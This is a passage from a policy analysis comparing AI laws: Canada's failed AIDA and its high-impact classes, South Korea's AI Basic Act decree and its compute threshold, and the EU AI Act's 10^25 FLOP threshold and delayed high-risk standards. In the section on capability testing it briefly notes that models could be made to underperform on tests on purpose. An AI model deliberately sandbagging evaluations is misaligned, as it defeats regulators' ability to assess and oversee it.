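2. decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, and of what type, at what cost and with what priority
3. biometric identification without consent, and the use of biometric data to assess behaviour or state of mind
4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices that another law already covered
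6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
7. police work.

The cabinet could add, change or delete a class by regulation. It would first have to consider the risks, their severity and extent, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already dealt with the matter. Champagne had replaced a blank with a provisional value and criteria for revising it. The EU's list of high-risk uses works similarly.

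This answered much of the objection about whom the law covered, but less of the objection about what they had to do. The amended bill had eight requirements for anyone putting a high-impact system on the market. Six referred directly to regulations. For instance, the assessment of harmful effects had to be "in accordance with the regulations", and the system had to include whatever human oversight features the regulations prescribed. A seventh, on the model inside the system, referred to another section that also relied on regulations. The eighth required companies to test their safety measures, but regulations would determine what those measures were.

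Companies with systems already on the market would have had until a day "prescribed by regulation" to comply, so they would have had no deadline until the cabinet chose one. A few duties could have worked without further detail. For example, anyone running an AI system that a person might mistake for a human would have had to promptly identify it as an AI.

The list also created disputes. Joli-Cœur had seen an outline of it in October and warned that it could capture systems of only moderate risk. The second class does look broad, because read literally it could cover software that calculates a discount on a phone contract. The government replied in its notes to the amendments that a low-risk use would need only minimal precautions, but this depended on what the regulations ended up requiring.

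In other respects the list was narrow. It omitted self-driving cars, which the companion document had used as an example. A later witness before a parliamentary committee, whose testimony is also on openparliament.ca, said that the classes mainly concerned decisions about people, although AI in factories can be dangerous too. The cabinet could have added classes later. The list did at least give critics something definite to dispute, unlike the original clause.

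The amendments changed how companies would learn whether the law covered them. The first version required every company to assess its own systems under the regulations. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows that Champagne removed that duty. Instead, a new AI and Data Commissioner could order a company to submit its assessment, and would then have to say whether the commissioner agreed and why. The commissioner also gained powers to investigate and audit, but would remain inside ISED, and the minister would do the commissioner's job if nobody held the post. At a hearing on 5 December, a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that the commissioner still could not enforce the law independently.

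### How the bill died

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session. According to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*, this stopped every bill then before Parliament, including C-27, which was under clause-by-clause review in committee. The immediate cause of the bill's failure was therefore unrelated to AI. The privacy law in the same bill, which had no comparable gap in its scope, failed too.

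The missing definition of "high-impact" AI may have contributed to Bill C-27's failure by slowing it down. The committee received the bill in April 2023 and waited seven months, until November, for the text of the AI amendments. But the bill stayed in committee for another 13 months after the list of high-impact uses arrived, so the missing definition was probably not the only obstacle.

The bill was delayed for many other reasons too. The AI provisions were in clause 39, after the entire privacy law, and several witnesses wanted to separate the two. The first complaints in Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, a lawyers' review of what went wrong, are that the government surprised many people by putting AI in a privacy bill and consulted little beforehand. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, stresses the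 political turbulence of the time.

The late amendments also drew a complaint from business. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the committee held only five hearings on AIDA after the amendments, and that businesses could testify at just one of them, on 7 February 2024. Large technology companies did appear, but the Chamber wanted MPs to hear from Canadian firms, as CKPGToday's *MPs to move on AI bill without testimony from Canadian companies* (2024) reports. This is probably the clearest way that leaving the scope out at first hurt the bill's prospects. The government had to add it halfway through, and people who had already given their views on the bill then wanted to be heard again.

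### Canada in late 2026

The Canadian government has not revived AIDA as a general law on high-impact systems. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that the government published a new AI strategy and introduced separate bills on online safety and privacy in the last two weeks before Parliament's 2026 summer break. So privacy and AI no longer depend on the same bill.

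The online safety measure, Bill C-34 of 10 June, would require companies that provide AI chatbots to act "responsibly", reduce the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content, and have a procedure for users who may be about to hurt themselves or others. Because the bill names a type of product, it avoids most of the trouble that AIDA had with the term "high-impact", but it is again uncertain what companies would have to do. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

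At the end of July, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, began consulting the public on the transparency of AI systems (The Canadian Press, *Human or AI bot?*, 2026). The amended AIDA of 2023 had included a rule on part of this subject. In September he promised a digital regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, 2026). Canada still relies on its general laws for uses such as hiring or policing, which were on Champagne's list.

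### What South Korea left to a decree

The Korean Act requires companies to tell people about generative and high-impact AI, manage the risks of the most powerful models, and take further precautions with high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The risk-management duties, in Article 32, apply to systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The Act gave no figure for this threshold and left it to a presidential decree.

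The Act itself names most of the high-impact fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and loans, and lets the decree add others. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that a system that is both high-impact and above the compute threshold must meet both sets of requirements.

The Ministry of Science and ICT released a draft decree in September 2025, more than eight months after the Act passed. It took public comments on a formal draft from 12 November to 22 December (Ministry of Science and ICT, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Two days after comments closed, the ministry announced that it would adopt the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), so the last comments probably received little attention. The decree took effect on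 the same day as the Act.

South Korea's decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. A model above it is covered only if it also uses the most advanced AI techniques and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials said that no model, domestic or foreign, yet met all three criteria.

The figure alone excludes some very large models, such as the 400-billion-parameter one in the earlier example. The two additional conditions make it debatable whether models above the figure are covered. Unlike the EU, Korea does not presume that they are.

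For high-impact systems, the ministry put much of the detail into guidelines, including one on how to determine whether a system qualifies. Companies can decide this themselves or ask the government, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains. Even after its amendments, AIDA would not have let companies request a ruling, since the Canadian commissioner would have ruled only on assessments that the commissioner had demanded.

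### Fines on hold

The ministry refused businesses' request to suspend the duties but postponed the penalties. For at least a year, it will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in unusual cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The first year ends on 22 January 2027, but officials have said they may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions, so the end date is also unsettled.

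South Korea's fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,300), and there are no criminal penalties, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The same report says that the government fines only companies that ignore an order to correct a violation, but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists failure to appoint a local representative as grounds for a fine. A large developer would spend more on lawyers to dispute the fine than on the fine itself. Canada's AIDA would have allowed fines of at least C$10 million.

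*South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government used the decree to weaken the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period's effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The article calls the period "multi-year", though the ministry announced only a minimum of one year. But its main point is sound, because a company that breaks the rules during the grace period is unlikely to pay a penalty.

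Korean civil society groups complained that the Act offers little protection to the people whom AI systems affect. By contrast, CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, asked the ministry for more precise definitions and objected to the draft decree's method of identifying high-impact systems and its requirements for impact assessments. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, criticised the Act for covering ordinary tools and for using a blunt compute threshold. ITIF wanted the government to judge how systems perform instead of requiring so much paperwork.

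The objection to compute has some merit because of distillation and better training methods, as discussed earlier. The fear of overreach is harder to justify for this threshold, since it covered no models when it took effect. Overreach is a more serious concern for the high-impact category, whose scope depends heavily on guidelines that the ministry can change.

### Why Korea filled its blank

| | AIDA as introduced | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | Korea's AI Basic Act |
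|---|---|---|---|
| Main term left open | All criteria for high-impact systems | Most details of the duties | The compute threshold |
| Who decides | The cabinet | The cabinet | The president, by decree |
| Deadline | None | None | In practice, 22 January 2026 |
| Criteria for the decision | None | Four factors, for changes to the list | None for the compute figure |
| If the decider does nothing | The duties cover no system | The list applies, but most duties lack content | The safety duties cover no model |

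Canada's cabinet never had the power to make the regulations because the bill never became law, so this comparison doesn't show that it was slower than Korea's. The two cases illustrate how undefined scope can affect a bill while it is in Parliament, as in Canada, and what happens to that scope after a law has passed, as in Korea.

The size of the task may help explain why the outcomes differed. The Korean ministry had to choose one number, and American rule-makers had already used 10^26. Canada's cabinet had to decide which parts of the economy the law would cover, a policy question that affects many more interests. The legislative wording does not explain the difference, since Korea's legislators gave no more guidance on the compute figure than Canada's drafters gave on high-impact systems.

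Both countries went through a political crisis, and politics mattered a great deal, but mainly through its timing. South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act less than two weeks after impeaching the president, and the country elected a new one in June 2025. The ministry kept working on the decree because the Act was already law. Canada's crisis came while its bill was still in committee.

The deadlines probably made a difference too. Korea's Act had a fixed starting date, and the ministry finished the decree just before it. Canada offers some evidence of the same effect. On 28 September 2023 the committee formally demanded the minister's draft amendments, and he sent an outline within five days and the full text within two months. Some of the work must already have been under way, because he had told the committee shortly before the demand that he was considering changes. Still, the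 government's own timetable had allowed 18 months just to consult on the regulations and draft them.

A fixed deadline does not guarantee that officials will decide well, or at all. EU legislators postponed their deadline when the technical standards were late. The Korean ministry met its deadline, but it set a threshold that no model had reached and promised not to collect most fines. Korea still got further than Canada, because companies and critics now have a figure to debate and the ministry can lower it without a new law.

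## The European Union's compute threshold for the most capable models

EU legislators wrote a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP into Article 51 of the AI Act, whereas South Korea's statute contained none and its ministry had to choose one. EU legislators also made the European Commission responsible for keeping the threshold up to date. Developers have therefore always known the figure, but they can't know when the Commission will change it or in which direction.

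### How a model comes under the stricter rules

The figure helps identify models in a category that the Act defines in words. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The FAQ's reason is that such a model could affect the whole EU market through its reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The definition is relative, so a model that met it in 2023 might not meet it in 2026, simply because the best models had improved.

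A relative definition is difficult to apply, especially before training, so the Act adds the presumption based on compute. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer would normally know days or weeks before the main training run that the model will cross the threshold, once the developer has fixed the design and allocated the chips.

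The provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in the category. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the presumption doesn't delay them. A company that notifies before training has no model to test, so Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare its design with those of existing models.

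The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the model's autonomy, and its reach among consumers and businesses. For business reach, the annex gives a figure of 10,000 registered business users. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the annex gives no weights and leaves it unclear whether every criterion matters in every case. A developer that has calculated its compute in advance can therefore still only guess how officials would weigh criteria such as its training data and number of customers.

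Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. With a systemic-risk model, the provider must also:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

Developers of open-source models lose their exemptions from some ordinary duties if their model falls into this category. Any provider can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means.

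These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### A duty to revise without a date

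Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The word "shall" makes this an obligation, but the clause sets no deadline or review interval.

The European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that it "may" update the threshold under this clause. In a later FAQ, it wrote that it "must" do so when necessary. The two wordings differ little in practice, because a body that has to act only when it thinks action is necessary has nearly as much freedom as one that may act when it likes.

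Under the same law, the Commission has a firmer duty to review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year. Another FAQ from the European Commission (2025) explains this duty but mentions no such review for the compute threshold. With an annual review of the threshold, the Commission could still leave the number unchanged, but it would have to reach a conclusion regularly, and critics could then dispute that conclusion.

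The missing date also makes the duty hard to enforce in court. EU governments can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so successfully after the Commission missed a legal deadline of December 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a government suing over it would first have to prove that a change had become necessary. Judges usually give the Commission wide latitude on technical questions, so the case would probably fail unless the threshold had become clearly unreasonable.

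The clause also leaves unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. It cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. But if the aim is to pick out only the leaders, more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can reach the current level. The Commission's 2024 answers favour that aim, describing the threshold as a way to "single out the most advanced models". They also mention the possibility of adding further thresholds, so the Commission could create a higher tier and keep the existing threshold unchanged.

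Article 51(3) also directs the Commission to supplement the "benchmarks and indicators" for judging high-impact capabilities, but Article 51 names none. So far, the provisional compute threshold is the only measure in the article that a developer can calculate.

The compute threshold has determined since August 2025 which companies have to notify the Commission, so Carey overstates the case in arguing that with an arbitrary threshold "no decision has really been made" because legislators postponed it. The criticism applies better to the phrase "high-impact capabilities", which Carey rightly calls recursive, since it defines an advanced model by comparison with the most advanced ones.

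### What the figure was meant to catch

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). Carey attributes the addition to ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022 and turned the negotiations towards what people then called foundation or frontier models. The Council and Parliament reached a deal in December 2023. Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces an earlier, differently numbered draft of the clause that already contained the 10^25 figure.

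The negotiators' reason for choosing that number is less clear. Even Erben and colleagues, who were advising the Commission, wrote only that the threshold was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced at the time.

Estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, support this explanation. They indicate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in the week of the deal, took about 5 × 10^25. A smaller American company reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its model Inflection-2. The negotiators had therefore set the threshold at about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and very few models exceeded it. A year later the Commission still described the developers of such models as "a handful of companies" and cited an estimate that training one cost tens of millions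 of euros.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the 33. The only EU developer was the French company Mistral, with two models.

This count differs from the number of models with duties under the Act. For example, it includes one that Meta was still training, and it treats a model and its fine-tuned variants as one. Many of the compute estimates are also rough. Where a developer disclosed little, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 could easily be below the threshold. The Commission should have better figures, because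 providers have to send it evidence with their notifications.

Forecasts were even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have crossed the threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models. A regulator could hardly plan its staffing from such a wide range, although even the low end was well above the few models of 2023.

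### What the Commission has done

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission called compute the "most suitable approach at present" for recognising general-purpose models and promised to keep looking for other criteria. Guidelines cannot amend the Act, so the 10^25 threshold did not change.

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. They cover compute, benchmarks, a model's reach, and when a modified model counts as a new one. The study on compute, by Erben and colleagues, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. At each review, officials would consider the number of models covered, recent gains in capability, and evidence that training had become more efficient. The Commission published these recommendations without adopting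 them.

A review of the threshold was on the Commission's list of priorities by February 2026, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A measure on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models was at the top of the list. The Commission had "de-prioritised" other items, including the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this meant dropping them for the year. LexisNexis also explains that the Commission can decide when to adopt such measures if the law sets no date, so action under Article 51(3) could have to wait behind other measures.

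Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of 8 July, changed many parts of the AI Act but not the threshold. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25 in Article 51 and marks no amendment there. So when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, the threshold was still the figure that negotiators had agreed in 2023.

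The Commission does not appear to have proposed a delegated act on the threshold since then. Parliament and the Council would normally still have been able to object in early December even to an act adopted in mid-September. In 2025, Carey expected the Commission to adjust the threshold often.

### The case for a higher number

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10^25 covers too many, including models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest on Epoch AI's list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Applying the three options to that list roughly shows what each would have covered in mid-2025. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, although Epoch AI judged them to be above 10^25.

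| Threshold (FLOP) | Models with an estimate at or above it | Total if some or all of the other eight also exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 33 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 (a tenth of the largest run) | 6 | 6 to 14 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 to 10 |

On these figures, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered fewer models than the experts' target of 10 to 20 at the time they recommended it, and the moving threshold came closer to that target. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a single increase to that level would soon have covered too many.

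Automatic increases have a different weakness. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the threshold had risen at that rate for the three years since the deal of December 2023, it would now be between

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 and 10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

Even the lower figure is above every estimate on Epoch AI's 2025 list, so a new model could use as much compute as Grok-3 and still be exempt, however capable it was. A formula based on the growth of compute works only while the most capable models keep using more compute. Erben and colleagues add that leading companies could influence a moving threshold by choosing what to disclose about their training runs.

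They also argue that a regulator can examine only so many models properly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, about one person for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list. But the Act makes providers test their own models and lets the Commission choose which ones to investigate. Even with the low threshold, a small team could read the notifications and inspect only the models that worry it.

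### The case for keeping it

A threshold that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high, because the provider of a harmless model that is covered already has the evidence about it and a strong reason to present it. If the threshold is too high and misses a dangerous model, officials receive no notification, so they have to find the model themselves and justify designating it under Annex XIII.

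Erben and colleagues are less worried about this risk, because the Commission's power to designate models means that the threshold need not be perfect. Their argument would be more convincing if the Commission were further along with the criteria for systemic risk. In February it had given them lower priority, while keeping the review that might raise the threshold. Raising the threshold before deciding how to use the designation power would leave a gap for capable models trained with little compute.

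Stability is another reason to keep the figure, though mainly a reason not to lower it. Developers plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training begins, and a large training run typically takes another 2 to 6 months. Lowering the threshold could impose new duties on a model already being planned or trained, while raising it would only remove duties. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that developers can plan even if the number changes.

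Leaving the threshold unchanged mainly hurts developers whose models have dropped behind the frontier but still exceed 10^25 FLOP. They have to evaluate and secure those models as if they were among the world's most advanced, or persuade the Commission to exempt them. This is a real burden for a smaller company, but the old threshold continues to protect the public in the meantime, whereas delay under Canada's bill would have left the public unprotected. The old threshold would no longer provide that protection if developers learned to train frontier models with less than 10^25 FLOP.

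### Testing ability instead

Compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do. Most improvement used to come from pretraining, the first stage of training, but developers now get more from later training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. They write that a compute threshold would stop working as an early warning if companies kept improving the same base model with little extra compute. Meyers and colleagues likewise want the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to reconsider its reliance on compute.

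A test of ability would be closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk, but someone would have to design it. Another of the Joint Research Centre's studies proposes combining a model's scores on many benchmarks and comparing the result with a reference model. The regulator would choose the reference model, and experts would update the method every six months. This method has the advantage of following the frontier directly, but the choice of reference model would be a new open parameter. Companies would have an incentive to lobby for a strong reference model so that fewer of their own models matched it.

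Companies could also make a model underperform on tests on purpose. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that a purely test-based rule would offer little legal certainty because models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks and researchers often replace the benchmarks. It recommends keeping the compute threshold for now and adding a capability-based alternative.

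Article 51 already allows a combination of this kind. Compute can trigger an early notification, and evidence of the model's capabilities can determine its classification after training. Providers would then need to know which tests count and what score would exempt them from the extra duties. The Commission could specify both under Article 51(3) without changing the 10^25 threshold.

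## The European Union's high-risk rules: late guidance and postponed dates

Developers could calculate whether their models exceeded the AI Act's compute threshold as soon as the related duties began. Makers of high-risk AI systems, the Act's other main category, had less detailed guidance. The statute describes which systems are high-risk and what their makers must do, but legislators relied on standards bodies and the Commission to turn those descriptions into instructions engineers could follow. Most of those instructions came late or haven't come yet, and in July 2026 Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties.

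### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the two routes to high-risk classification in Article 6 of the Act. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices.

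Under the second route, a system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies. The listed uses fall into eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The EU's law had this list from the start, whereas Canada's government added one 17 months after introducing its bill. The Commission can add uses by delegated act if they belong to one of the eight areas and are at least as risky as those already listed.

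The Digital Omnibus on AI is known mainly for its delays, but it also narrowed the high-risk category. The product route relied on a vague term, "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council redefined. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An engineer whose software tunes a boiler to save fuel therefore still has to determine whether its failure would create such a danger. The Omnibus also excludes products that need an outside assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference.

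### An exemption that providers apply to themselves

Annex III could easily catch trivial software, so Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
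- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The fourth condition is the loosest, since almost any tool that scores people prepares a decision that someone else will make. Legislators limited its effect with an exception under which a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating such things as a person's performance at work, health or behaviour.

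No authority approves the exemption in advance. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, although it benefits from the exemption. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's copy of the law's preamble, confirms that national authorities can ask for the document. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and it can fine the provider for misclassifying the system to escape the duties.

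The provider must also register the exempted system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it but deleted two of the required items, including a short summary of why the system is not high-risk. A journalist or a rejected job applicant will be able to see which of the four conditions a company relies on, but not the company's explanation of why that condition applies.

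The four conditions are provisional because the Commission can change them by delegated act. It may add or modify a condition if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that some systems on the list are harmless, and it must delete one if similar evidence shows that doing so is necessary to protect people. No change may lower the overall level of protection. These criteria are much firmer than the "when necessary" standard for changing the compute threshold. But most of the evidence would come from observing how providers use the exemption, so postponing the duties also delays the evidence.

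### What standards and guidelines were supposed to supply

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system, among other things. The Act states these requirements in general terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", for example, and the system must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy. An engineer cannot work out from either phrase how many more errors a hiring tool may make with older applicants than with younger ones.

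Harmonised standards were supposed to provide the detail. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects. The European Parliament's research service records that the deadlines for both the standards and the Commission's own work then slipped.

| Material | Original deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | April 2025, later moved to August 2025 | One in force, the rest in development |
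| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft published on 19 May 2026 |
| Template for plans to monitor systems after sale | 2 February 2026 | Replaced by guidance due on 2 September 2027 |

The one finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It created a presumption of compliance only on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, more than 17 months after the original deadline.

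CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". The standard is a useful start because it gives companies a framework for documenting and controlling how they build AI. But a company can have excellent procedures and still not know how accurate or fair its product has to be. The standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were among those still to come.

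The subject matter is part of the difficulty. Standards committees work by consensus and have long experience with matters like the strength of a lift cable. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Euronews (2025) that the EU was for the first time using standards to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. He objected to the Commission handing such policy to a private body at all. Deciding how much bias to tolerate does require weighing conflicting interests, and the Court of Justice reserves that kind of choice for legislators when they delegate to the Commission. A defender could answer that the legislators made the main choice when they required protection against bias, and that somebody has to specify the measurements.

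Outsiders have trouble following the work on EU AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the public cannot see the agendas, minutes or membership of JTC 21, the committee responsible. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, with a letter to the Commission's president. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would let critics see where the work is stuck, but would not necessarily speed it up.

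The standards bodies tried to catch up. In the autumn of 2025, their technical board, which is responsible for timely delivery, took two decisions to support JTC 21, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

If the standards bodies miss their deadline, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, and a company that follows these gets the same presumption of compliance. The legislators list the "delayed availability" of common specifications among their reasons for the Omnibus, so this fallback had not worked either. It depended on the Commission, which was already behind with its own guidelines.

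### The classification guidelines

Those guidelines were meant to explain Article 6 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The draft arrived 106 days late, 75 days before the duties were due to begin. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft until 23 June 2026, then extended it to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). On the timetable then in force, the consultation would have ended ten days before companies had to comply.

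No final version of the guidelines appears to exist. The Commission planned to adopt one by the end of 2026, as EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) also reports. It had promised to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board met on 18 November, but Uuk's (2026) account of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no discussion of the guidelines. The next meeting is expected in March. The Commission may have consulted the Board by other means, so it could still meet its target.

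The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leave the requirements for high-risk systems to further guidelines, so even the final text will settle less than companies would like. The draft also predates the Omnibus, so the Commission has to revise the treatment of safety components to match the new definition.

*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) suggests that the postponement might offset the delay in guidance. For companies, it largely does. If the Commission publishes the guidelines in December 2026, companies will have almost a year before the duties on Annex III uses apply, compared with the six months the original Act intended.

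### Conditional dates or fixed dates

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it wanted to tie the start of the duties to the arrival of the missing material. Once the Commission decided that adequate support for compliance, such as standards or guidelines, was available, the duties would begin six months later for Annex III uses and twelve months later for Annex I products. If it never decided this, or decided too late, the duties would begin anyway on a last possible date.

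| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law as adopted | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the last possible dates, giving up only the chance of an earlier start. Under the Commission's proposal, if it had found the material adequate in March 2027, the Annex III duties would have applied from that September, three months before the date in the adopted law. The Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027 for those duties to start any earlier than they will under the adopted law. The loss was fairly small because only one standard was finished by October 2026, although the proposal would have let the Commission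 rely on guidelines if the standards were still missing.

In their recitals, the legislators attribute the postponement to delays in producing standards, common specifications and guidance, and in setting up national authorities. They judged that these delays could raise costs significantly, and that keeping the original date was therefore not justified. They wanted the supporting material ready in good time to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays, which are also good reasons for a fixed date. A company can plan for 2 December 2027, whereas under the proposal it might have had only six months' notice and would have had to guess what the Commission considered adequate.

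A conditional date can also give the people who write standards a reason to delay. Companies supply many of these experts, and under the Commission's proposal a slow committee would have postponed those companies' duties. The proposal limited this incentive by setting last possible dates, which made it better designed than an open-ended condition. It also specified who would decide and included a fallback that protected the public. Its weak point was the word "adequate", which gave critics little basis for holding the Commission to account.

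The new fixed dates could be postponed, as the previous fixed dates were. The new law keeps the old fallback, and legislators have now shown that they will change the law to avoid it. A company that expects another postponement has a reason to delay preparing, and if enough companies delay, the case for another postponement gets stronger. The recitals ask the Commission to have everything ready "in due time", but recitals are not binding on their own.

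### A CV-screening tool on three dates

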